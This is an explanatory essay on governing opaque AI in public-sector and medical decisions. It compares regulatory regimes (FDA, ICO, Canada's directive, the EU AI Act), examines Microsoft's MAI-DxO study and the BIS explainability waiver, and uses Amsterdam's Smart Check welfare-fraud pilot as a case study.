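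Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for machines than for people. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. Its stability software relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the plane's nose down. An everyday explanation would be that the software "believed" the plane was climbing, but to prevent another crash, engineers also needed to know how heavily it relied on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people are more responsible for what software does because it is much easier to redesign than a brain.

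The point about responsibility is good, but the crash is a better argument for disclosure than for interpretability. Engineers could find the flaw by examining the design. A neural network may have an equally well-documented design but a fault somewhere in its millions of weights.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human and machine opacity differ in kind. Human thinking is hidden, but it is much the same from person to person and changes slowly, so people have learned what to expect from it. Opaque AI systems vary widely and change fast, and they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

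Scale also matters. Suppose 50 caseworkers handle 2,000 claims each, and one of them distrusts anyone who has recently changed bank accounts. His prejudice can affect 2,000 claims, and a colleague who reviews one of them may well disagree. A model with the same flaw applies it to all 100,000. However, caseworkers can also make the same errors as each other, since they share training, guidance and often prejudices. Hill's claim that human thinking is fairly uniform suggests this too. A single model is also easier to test than 50 people, and a correction to it applies to every later decision.

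Another difference is that a tribunal can question a caseworker. Even if his stated reasons are partly invented, the questions may bring out something he overlooked, such as the violent partner the claimant had just left, and he can change his mind. He can also lose his job over a careless decision. Someone else has to answer for a model's result. Durán and Jongsma see little difficulty in this, because doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they do not fully understand.

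### How regulators admit opaque medical software

Medical device regulators already judge software largely by its performance. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Its result indicates whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient, without a specialist looking at the image. The manufacturer had tested it in a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics. The software detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7% of those who did not, against targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

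IDx-DR looks for particular signs of disease, so it is less opaque than a network that goes straight from image to result. But the FDA's rule for this type of software does not require that design. Manufacturers must describe the algorithm, test it clinically under the expected conditions of use, and provide training for users. A fully opaque network could meet these requirements and then work without a doctor's review. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against such autonomous black boxes, though not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

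Most image-reading software reaches the American market by a shorter route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The evidence often consists of tests on stored images, much less than the trials London wants. In Great Britain, manufacturers also need clinical evidence, and an independent approved body reviews it for all but the lowest-risk devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have also faced stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale.

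Regulators ask for transparency, but mostly about the product as a whole. The joint principles that the American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2024 cover a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. A manufacturer that cannot supply the logic can still tell a hospital which patients it tested the device on and where the device performs badly.

The FDA has also tried to deal with models that change by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. The plan covers changes to the model but not changes at the hospital, such as new scanners.

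### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The newest support for this view is a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied the study's publication in *Science* in October, reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. Park (2026), in the Korean news report *“Better than a doctor”*, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% of them right.

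These gaps are far larger than the one or two points that usually separate readable and opaque models on tabular data. No scorecard could interview a patient and choose the next test, so the realistic alternative to the system is a doctor. If even half the advantage held up in practice, a hospital that refused the system because nobody could fully explain it would leave many patients with the wrong diagnosis.

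The AI's advantage on the hard cases would be smaller in many hospitals, because the doctors in the comparison were generalists. The Chinese report *Microsoft launches AI medical diagnosis system* (IT Home, 2026) notes that specialists or multidisciplinary teams would normally handle such cases. The comparison is still relevant to a rural clinic that has no specialist to call.

IT Home also reports that much of the system's ability came from the underlying language models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. Companies replace such models often, so a hospital that installs the system a year later may be using different models from those in the study and would want to see new results.

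Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. Microsoft acknowledged that it had tested an earlier version on curated case records, not live patients, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*. Real patients forget when the pain began or understate how much they drink. Medical journals also choose cases because they are unusual, whereas most people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing rare. A system good at finding rare diseases might send some of these patients for tests and treatment they do not need. The study did not establish patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), so it could not show whether this would happen.

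Park reports that Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, involving real patients in its emergency department and on its wards. The new study should show how the system handles people who give incomplete or confusing answers. But the emergency cases in the *Science* study came from a database of the same hospital's records, so good results there would not show how well the system works in other hospitals.

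## The view that safeguards can make up for missing explanation

Most regulators take the view that an organisation may use a system that nobody can fully explain if it performs well and extra safeguards make up for the missing explanation. This is a third view, between banning opaque systems and accepting them on performance alone. The more harm an error could do, the more safeguards the organisation needs.

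Some regulators are stricter. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a model bought from a supplier as unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. American and Japanese regulators let banks adapt their checks. An American bank that cannot inspect how a supplier's model works may rely more on testing how the output changes with the inputs and on comparing the results with those of other models.

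### The explainability waiver

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues state this view most clearly in a September 2025 paper on financial regulation for the Bank for International Settlements. The paper is their own proposal for banks and insurers, not the Bank's policy. They prefer models that are explainable by design, at least for critical decisions. They say a firm that uses an opaque model should add explanation tools, probably several, because one tool may not give everyone the information they need. The firm should also set an explainability standard for each use, with stricter standards where customers or regulators will want reasons or where errors would have serious consequences.

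A developer who chooses a complex model over a simpler one would have to justify the choice by showing how much better the complex model performs across scenarios with substantially different inputs. If the complex model still does not meet the explainability standard, the regulator could grant a waiver on three conditions.

The model must perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The benefits office's opaque model would not qualify, because its lead over the readable one was within the margin of error.

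The gap between the model's explainability and the standard must also be limited, and the regulator should consider how risky the use is. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not say how to measure the gap, but they treat explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor might conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent". A lending model might have a small gap if several tools consistently identified the same main factors but could not show how the model combined them. The gap would be much larger for a language model that wrote fluent reasons with no known connection to how it reached its answer.

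The last condition is a set of safeguards:

- **Stability tests.** The firm, and sometimes an outside tester, frequently checks that the model gives consistent results. A benefits office could resubmit 500 old claims each month and count how many scores changed. This matters especially for language models, which choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently.
- **Monitoring.** Staff keep checking whether outputs remain consistent as conditions vary.
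- **Human oversight and better data management.** These are meant to compensate for the missing explanation.
- **Circuit breakers.** An automatic mechanism stops the model in extreme or unexpected situations. If the benefits office's model normally flags 2% of claims, the office could have it shut off on any day when it flags more than 4%.

If a model could seriously harm consumers or the firm, the firm should also be ready to stop using it as soon as a relevant flaw appears.

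Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain types of risk, or setting a floor that limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. A public body could similarly limit what a model's output can do. For example, the benefits office could let a score bring forward a check on a claim but never delay a payment.

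A waiver is harder to justify when a public body uses the model. Someone who distrusts an insurer's model can often buy a policy elsewhere, but a benefits claimant has only one benefits office. A bank has a reason to watch its model closely because it loses its own money when it misjudges borrowers, while the benefits office loses little by checking an honest claimant. The bank also has a supervisor who can refuse the waiver. The office might be waiving a standard it set itself, so it would need approval from someone outside the programme.

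Shutting a system off is also harder for a public body. A bank can stop offering a type of loan for a week, but people still need their benefits paid and their scans read. A circuit breaker is useful only if the public body has kept enough trained staff to do the work without the model.

### The British conditions for a "black box"

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, that applies to public bodies as well as companies. According to the ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, an organisation should use a "black box" model only if:

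- it has thoroughly considered the potential impacts and risks in advance;
- the use and the organisation's own capacity and resources support responsible design and implementation;
- added explanation tools make the system explainable enough for its field, which includes giving affected people meaningful information about the reasons for a result.

It should also keep a record of how it came to choose the model.

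The condition on capacity could rule out many small public bodies, because a council with no analyst cannot check a supplier's explanation tool. The condition on tools is stricter than the waiver, which allows human oversight and other controls to compensate for weak explanations. Under the British guidance, an organisation without adequate tools should not use the model. But the ICO also expects organisations to tell staff and affected people that these tools do not give a full picture of an opaque model, so the effect of the condition depends on how much explanation counts as adequate.

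Under the guidance, organisations should also prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes when they use data about people's behaviour, demographic characteristics or social circumstances, because of the risk of bias and discrimination. Staff who can read a model can spot an unfair rule, like the scorecard's points for a new bank account, and challenge it.

The ICO recommends the same caution for less conventional data, such as social media posts or phone sensor readings. An organisation that uses location data to judge credit risk should record what the data is supposed to reveal about the borrower and why that is relevant. This would be difficult if the model had found a pattern nobody could interpret.

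The ICO allows more complexity when systems use biological or physical data, for example to predict protein structures or steer vehicles. A protein's shape does not depend on how officials treated anyone in the past, and researchers can often check a prediction by measurement. In safety-critical uses, organisations should give heavy weight to accuracy, security, reliability and robustness.

The hospital has more freedom than the benefits office to use an opaque model for cancer screening, because the model analyses biological data. The model could still be biased if its training images come mostly from one group of patients. If it also uses a patient's postcode or record of missed appointments, the hospital has to consider the concerns that apply to both kinds of data.

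Some banks and insurers use a readable model for decisions and run an opaque one alongside it for comparison. The ICO accepts this, but expects the opaque model to meet the same explainability standards once its results influence decisions. The guidance would therefore still apply to a benefits office that gave caseworkers an official scorecard and showed them a neural network's score beside it.

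### Rules for public bodies in four jurisdictions

The American government's rules for its own agencies are in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. Canada's rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Australian Government's technical standard for its own AI covers explainability in *Provide explainability based on the use case*. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies as well as public bodies.

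| | United States | Canada | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to services | System makes or supports an administrative decision about a client; duties rise over four impact levels | Agency uses an AI system | System has a use that the Act lists as high-risk, or is a safety component of certain regulated products |
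| **Evidence** | Tests before use, impact assessment, independent review inside the agency, monitoring | Published impact assessment, bias tests, monitoring; expert peer review from level II | Account of the system's capabilities and limitations | Provider must address bias, accuracy, robustness and other risks |
| **Explanation** | None among the minimum practices | General explanation at the lowest level; individual explanation of refusals at higher levels | Agency must explain the system and should explain its outputs | Users must be able to interpret the output |
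| **Human role** | Oversight suited to the use; human review on appeal where appropriate | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Explanation may cover when people need to intervene | Design must allow human oversight |
| **Exceptions** | Agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements | No waiver procedure; deputy head approves level III systems and the Treasury Board level IV | None in the statement on explainability | Provider can document that a listed use poses no significant risk |

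M-25-21 does not require agencies to explain individual outputs. Its seven minimum practices cover testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. Under a separate passage, agencies' internal policies should aim to promote models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". A federal benefits agency could therefore use a neural network to detect fraud without adding an explanation tool, although other laws might still require it to give reasons. The agency would not need access to the model, because it could test the system by submitting queries or by sending the supplier test data and getting the results back.

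Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose excusing a firm from part of the explainability standard if it adopts other safeguards. In the United States, by contrast, M-25-21 sets no explainability standard and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the safeguards themselves. The officer must find in writing that a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also recertify the waiver every year, report it to the White House budget office within 30 days and publish a summary.

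Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people must be able to opt out of a pilot. Opting out is feasible in a hospital trial, but a fraud model would be useless if dishonest claimants could opt out of it.

Canada requires much more explanation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that only assist officials, even when an officer makes the final decision. The version of the directive that took effect in April 2023 requires departments using higher-impact systems to give clients a meaningful explanation in plain language whenever a decision denies them a benefit or service or involves regulatory action. But a claimant whom the model sent for a needless fraud check might get no individual explanation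 if the office then paid the claim.

Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to improve transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows how demanding an explanation rule can be. It would have required departments to tell a refused client the principal factors behind the system's output, for example by describing a decision tree or the weights of certain factors. An official using a scorecard could do this by copying out the rules that applied, but one using a neural network would have to trust an explanation tool.

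Under the Australian standard, by contrast, agencies must explain what a system can and cannot do, but only "should" explain its outputs to users. An agency could meet the mandatory part with a good description of a neural network, including the kinds of case it handles badly. Such a description would help a hospital choosing a product more than a patient who wanted to know about her own scan.

### The AI Act and its new dates

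The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops a system, and some on the "deployer" that uses it. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including decisions on public benefits, and would probably cover the benefits office's model. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The hospital's model would probably meet this test.

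Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This requirement does not ban neural networks, since a provider might satisfy it with clear instructions, known error rates and a tool that highlights the suspicious part of a scan. Article 14 requires human oversight, and Article 86 gives some affected people a right to an explanation.

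None of the detailed requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I.
- **2 August 2030** for older systems intended for public authorities.

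Systems already in use by the first two dates are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if nothing about them changes.

The exemption for older systems depends on when the supplier first sold that type and model, so it can also cover later purchases. If a company sells a fraud model to one agency in November 2027, another agency could buy the same unchanged model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. Medical products may also face fewer duties under the AI Act. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where requirements can be limited because product laws already give equivalent protection.

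### A common procedure

These rules and proposals differ in what they require, but a public body considering an opaque system can combine their main elements into one procedure.

1. Describe the decision, the people it affects and the worst that an error could do to them.
2. Before looking at any product, decide who needs an explanation and what they need it for.
3. Compare the opaque model with an interpretable one and with current practice. If the interpretable model does about as well, use that.
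4. Find out how much of the explanation from step 2 the opaque model and its tools can supply, and write down what is missing.
5. Test the system on the kinds of people, equipment and conditions it will meet in use, and get an independent review of the results.
6. For each missing explanation and each weakness in the evidence, choose a safeguard, name the person responsible for it and set the result that would make the body stop using the system.
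7. Have a senior official outside the project decide in writing whether to accept the system, accept it for a narrower use, allow only a pilot, or refuse it.

An official can reasonably accept a system in full if the tests cover all the intended uses and a safeguard covers each remaining gap. If the results are good only for some people or conditions, the official can limit the system to those. A pilot is appropriate when the missing evidence can come only from real use and the body can collect it without exposing many people to harm. Otherwise the official should refuse the system.

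Suppose the hospital applies this to the screening system, which should miss fewer cancers than the current arrangement, based on a trial elsewhere. The worst error is a missed cancer that becomes untreatable. Radiologists need to know where on the image the system has found something suspicious, and the hospital needs to know when the system is likely to fail. Patients need to know, at least, that the hospital uses software and how often it is wrong.

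The hospital has stored images from two years in which 1,600 patients had cancer, and enough time has passed for most missed cancers to have been found. The opaque system misses cancer in 232 of these patients, compared with 240 missed by radiologists at the time. The best interpretable network misses 260, so it is not a good substitute. A tool marks the area of an image that the opaque system flagged, but cannot show what about that area mattered. Nobody can therefore predict how the system will respond to images from different scanners, and the hospital uses two makes.

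| Scanner | Cancers | Missed by radiologists | Missed by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make A | 1,200 | 180 (15%) | 144 (12%) |
| Make B | 400 | 60 (15%) | 88 (22%) |

The overall total did not show a serious failure on images from make B. On those images, the system would miss about 14 more cancers a year than radiologists do, while on images from make A it would miss about 18 fewer. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The hospital should refuse the system for make B. For make A, it still needs to check that using the system does not lead to many more biopsies of healthy people.

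Tests on stored images cannot show how radiologists will behave once they can see the system's output. The official therefore allows a pilot on make A in which a radiologist reads every image before seeing the system's result, so patients keep the protection they have now. If the pilot goes well, the hospital can accept the system for make A only. A circuit breaker would reject images from any other make. It would also return the work to radiologists if the share of flagged images moved outside its usual range. The hospital would repeat the tests after any major update to the scanners.

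The benefits office would not get past the third step, because its readable model did about as well as the opaque one.

### Whether one safeguard can replace another

The main objection to this view is that it treats safeguards as interchangeable when each one deals with a different failure. Stability tests detect erratic results, but they can miss a model that wrongly penalises everyone who has changed bank accounts, because its results can be perfectly consistent. Monitoring detects a rise in errors only if the body eventually learns which outputs were wrong, and the benefits office never learns this about most claims. A caseworker can correct an error only if something in the file reveals it. A circuit breaker limits how long a fault lasts only if something triggers it.

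Canada's scoring system shows how letting safeguards make up for missing explanation can go wrong. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that sets a system's impact level, scores risk out of 169 points. Only 15 of these come from the section on the algorithm, which includes whether its outputs can be explained. A separate section gives up to 77 points for safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of those points has its risk score reduced by 15%, whichever safeguards it chose.

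Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. That puts it at level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department earns 62 points for safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%. That puts the system at level II, where it can make decisions without direct human involvement. The department may have earned those points for consultation, privacy and record-keeping, none of which would catch the errors that the person would have caught.

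Under the tool's instructions, departments should also select the lowest-scoring answer to any question they cannot answer. For a question about risk, this presumably means that not knowing counts as low risk, when for an opaque system it should count as higher risk.

Defenders can reply that safeguards are meant to be cumulative. Once a Canadian system has its impact level, the department must meet all the requirements for that level and cannot offer extra training in place of peer review. American agencies must follow every minimum practice unless they get a waiver. This is a good answer to the charge that the rules let bodies pick the easiest safeguards, though it does not justify the Canadian discount. It is less convincing for the explainability waiver, because Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list safeguards that regulators could require but do not say which failures each must cover.

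Adding safeguards also helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 claims, and two later checks would each catch half of the errors on its own. If the checks are independent, 25 errors remain. If both rely on the same faulty tax record, the second may catch nothing that the first missed, leaving 50. A public body can reduce this problem by giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the claimant's own account. But if the law or basic fairness entitles the claimant to know why the model flagged her claim, more tests and reviewers will not provide the reason.

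## The view that some systems should be refused whatever the safeguards

People who take a fourth view think that officials should first ask whether a system's output justifies what they do with it, and refuse the system if it does not. For example, an employer could use a readable, accurate model to predict how long job applicants would stay, have a manager review each result, and reject people with low scores for lacking diligence. But people leave jobs because the pay is bad or a better offer comes along, so the score is poor evidence of diligence, and neither a clearer explanation nor a better-trained manager would change that.

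### What a score can be taken to mean

The hiring example comes from *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), in which Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee argue that an institution must establish three kinds of validity before relying on a claim about a person. Construct validity means the output measures what the institution takes it to measure. Internal validity means the evidence supports the relationship the institution asserts, at least in the setting it studied. External validity means the evidence also supports that relationship for the people, places and times in which the institution will use the system.

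Leaving something out of a model can undermine all three. Suppose a university predicts students' marks from their test scores and treats the prediction as a measure of their potential. If marks also depend on the quality of a student's school, omitting that factor changes the weight on test scores by

β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁),

where X₁ is the test score, X₂ is school quality and β₂ is the effect of school quality on marks. Suppose both are measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of 0.5, and that one standard deviation is worth three marks for test scores and two for school quality. The model without school quality will give test scores a weight of 3 + 2 × 0.5, or four marks. It may still predict well, but a university that reads a low prediction as a lack of ability is partly holding a student's school against her.

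Even if a public body's model predicts recorded outcomes accurately, Mukundan and colleagues show that this cannot settle what a score means. Let o stand for everything in the records and z for something unrecorded, such as whether a claimant meant to deceive. The records show how often each combination of facts occurs, p(o), but not the chance of deceit given those facts, q(z | o). Without further assumptions, any choice of q gives a complete account, p(o) × q(z | o), that fits the records equally well.

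Suppose investigators record fraud in 30% of claims where the declared income differs from the tax record. Perhaps all the claimants recorded as fraudulent meant to cheat, or only a third did and the investigators misread the others' honest mistakes. The records would be identical in both cases, and a model that gave such claims a 30% chance of fraud would look perfectly accurate. To tell the two cases apart, the office would need different evidence, such as whether the claimants had reported the same income correctly to another agency. Another million records of the same kind would not help, and neither would publishing the model.

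This argument does not favour readable models. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a system can validly detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, because doctors have defined the disease clinically and it leaves visible signs on the retina. An opaque cancer-screening network could therefore pass the argument's test even though a ten-rule fraud scorecard fails it. The argument is also weaker against modest conclusions. A benefits office's records may well support the conclusion that claims like this one often contain wrong figures, but they would not justify treating the claimant as a fraudster.

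### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to write a "Validity Case" for each claim that affects people. The institution would state the claim, show that its data support it, and examine what could undermine it. It would also explain why the evidence applies locally, what use the evidence justifies, who must answer a challenge, and what would make the institution stop. An assessor, who would be independent where the consequences are severe, would then reach one of four findings.

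| Finding | Response | How it could arise in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | The office calls its score a measure of dishonesty |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or hold off | The office has tested the model only on claims that staff chose to investigate |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with monitoring | The score reliably finds wrong figures, so staff may use it to ask for corrections |
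| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | Suspend use and reconsider past decisions | Most people recorded as fraudsters turn out to have made honest mistakes |

The legal argument extends a 2017 ruling in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Mukundan and colleagues argue that the dignity and autonomy behind that right also require institutions to justify what they infer about people. They concede that nobody has yet shown that the Validity Case works, and that a completed template would not prove anything by itself.

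### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, would presume a whole class of systems illegitimate. Their target is machine learning that predicts a person's future so that an institution can make a decision about that person. COMPAS qualifies, but hand-written welfare rules do not, and nor do police maps that rank areas instead of people. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection. They found at least partial evidence of seven problems in all eight:

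- A good prediction may not show what to do. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring will not keep her.
- The data may measure the wrong thing. One health programme used patients' costs to estimate their needs, although people with poor access to care cost less.
- The system may be used on different people from those in its training data. In some places that used one American pre-trial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data, and courts detained too many people.
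- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A model with two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS with 137.
- If an outcome is more common in one group than another, the error rates cannot be equal on every measure.
- Giving people a proper way to contest results uses up the staff time that the system was supposed to save.
- People adapt to the system. A proposal to give kidneys to the patients expected to live longest afterwards would have given people a reason to neglect their kidneys while young.

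These are good reasons to make developers and agencies prove their case, which is what Wang and colleagues mainly want, but they are weaker evidence that any particular new system will fail. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because these systems were consequential, and more than half of their 56 judgements (eight systems times seven problems) rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. They also accept that a system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm.

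Wang and colleagues' definition probably doesn't cover the benefits office's model, because the model assesses a claim someone has already made and is trained on investigators' past findings. They call this automating judgement, and warn that such a model reproduces the biases of the people whose judgements it copies.

One alternative they suggest is to allocate scarce places or grants by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. The office could apply the same idea to fraud checks by choosing claims at random. This would treat claimants equally, but if 3% of claims were fraudulent, 2,000 random checks would find about 60 frauds, compared with the model's 600, and the office would investigate about 1,940 honest people instead of 1,400.

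### Making the agency justify the system first

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) would put the burden of proof on the agency for any high-stakes algorithm. Green thinks rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt bad systems and then blame frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted the software was wrong 96% of the time.

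Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin ruling that allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes decisions, so it has to be good enough to change them.

Green proposes that an agency first write a report explaining why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual judgement.

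| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or wholly decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether a wrong figure was fraud or a mistake takes a lot of discretion, so under this scheme an untrustworthy fraud model should have no role in that decision.

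If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would first have to show that the oversight works. Researchers would test how members of the public use the algorithm, then repeat the experiment with the officials who would work with it. The agency could adopt the system only if decisions improved and people could catch its errors. It would then publish the report and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

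### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers were doing this by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

Amsterdam chose an interpretable model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it was an explainable boosting machine, a type of generalised additive model. The model used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

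The safeguards were extensive. *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, lists impact assessments on data protection and human rights, as well as training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. One official would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide.

The training data were weaker. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city used 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the cases in the data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, which is the construct validity problem that Mukundan and colleagues describe.

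In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory group that included benefit recipients, asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. More safeguards might not have persuaded such opponents. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

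The city first tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship, but the size of the bias depended on how it was measured.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
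| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The developers retrained the model. Among applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating, they gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. This removed most of the gap, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

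In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve one than those caseworkers had picked. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

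openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, gives a different account, in which the pilot did well on its chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. Lighthouse Reports offers more detailed evidence, although the city ran the analyses itself and could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

Some of these failures may have been fixable. The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, because errors were much more common in the training data than among new applicants. The gap between women and men could have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the gap of 18 would have a 95% margin of error of about 26. Staff wanted another year of testing. But the pilot's manager said the city could not "definitely" show that the model did not discriminate, and a larger trial would have exposed more applicants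 to needless investigations.

Smart Check is good evidence that interpretability is not sufficient. Staff could see how each fact affected a score, but they did not learn until the pilot that the bias would reverse or that the model would pick cases no better than caseworkers did. An opaque model trained on the same labels could have failed in the same way, so the case does not count against interpretable models in particular.

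Amsterdam would have struggled to meet Green's conditions. Council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

### Two British reports

In *AI and the Public Sector* (2026), a paper for the campaign group Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that members of the public should not have to find and challenge harmful systems themselves. He wants public bodies to assess the effects on human rights before using a system, and to get fresh authorisation before using it for a new purpose. He also calls for regular audits, compulsory incident reports, less dependence on single suppliers, open-source alternatives and an independent regulator. Most of these are safeguards, but he also proposes "sunset clauses" for high-risk systems, under which approval would expire after a set time. A public body would then have to justify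 keeping a system, rather than critics having to get it withdrawn.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee would ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. The committee also wants developers to bear more responsibility, because they can now pass liability to organisations less able to prevent harm. The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

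Neither report recommends refusing every opaque system. Like Green, the committee would ban some uses because of what they do to people, however well the software works.

### What refusal leaves in place

The main reply is that refusing a system leaves existing human decisions in place, with their own errors and hidden reasons. Amsterdam's tests found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had chosen to go back to a biased process by stopping the pilot. The city promised a report on human bias in that process but postponed it several times.

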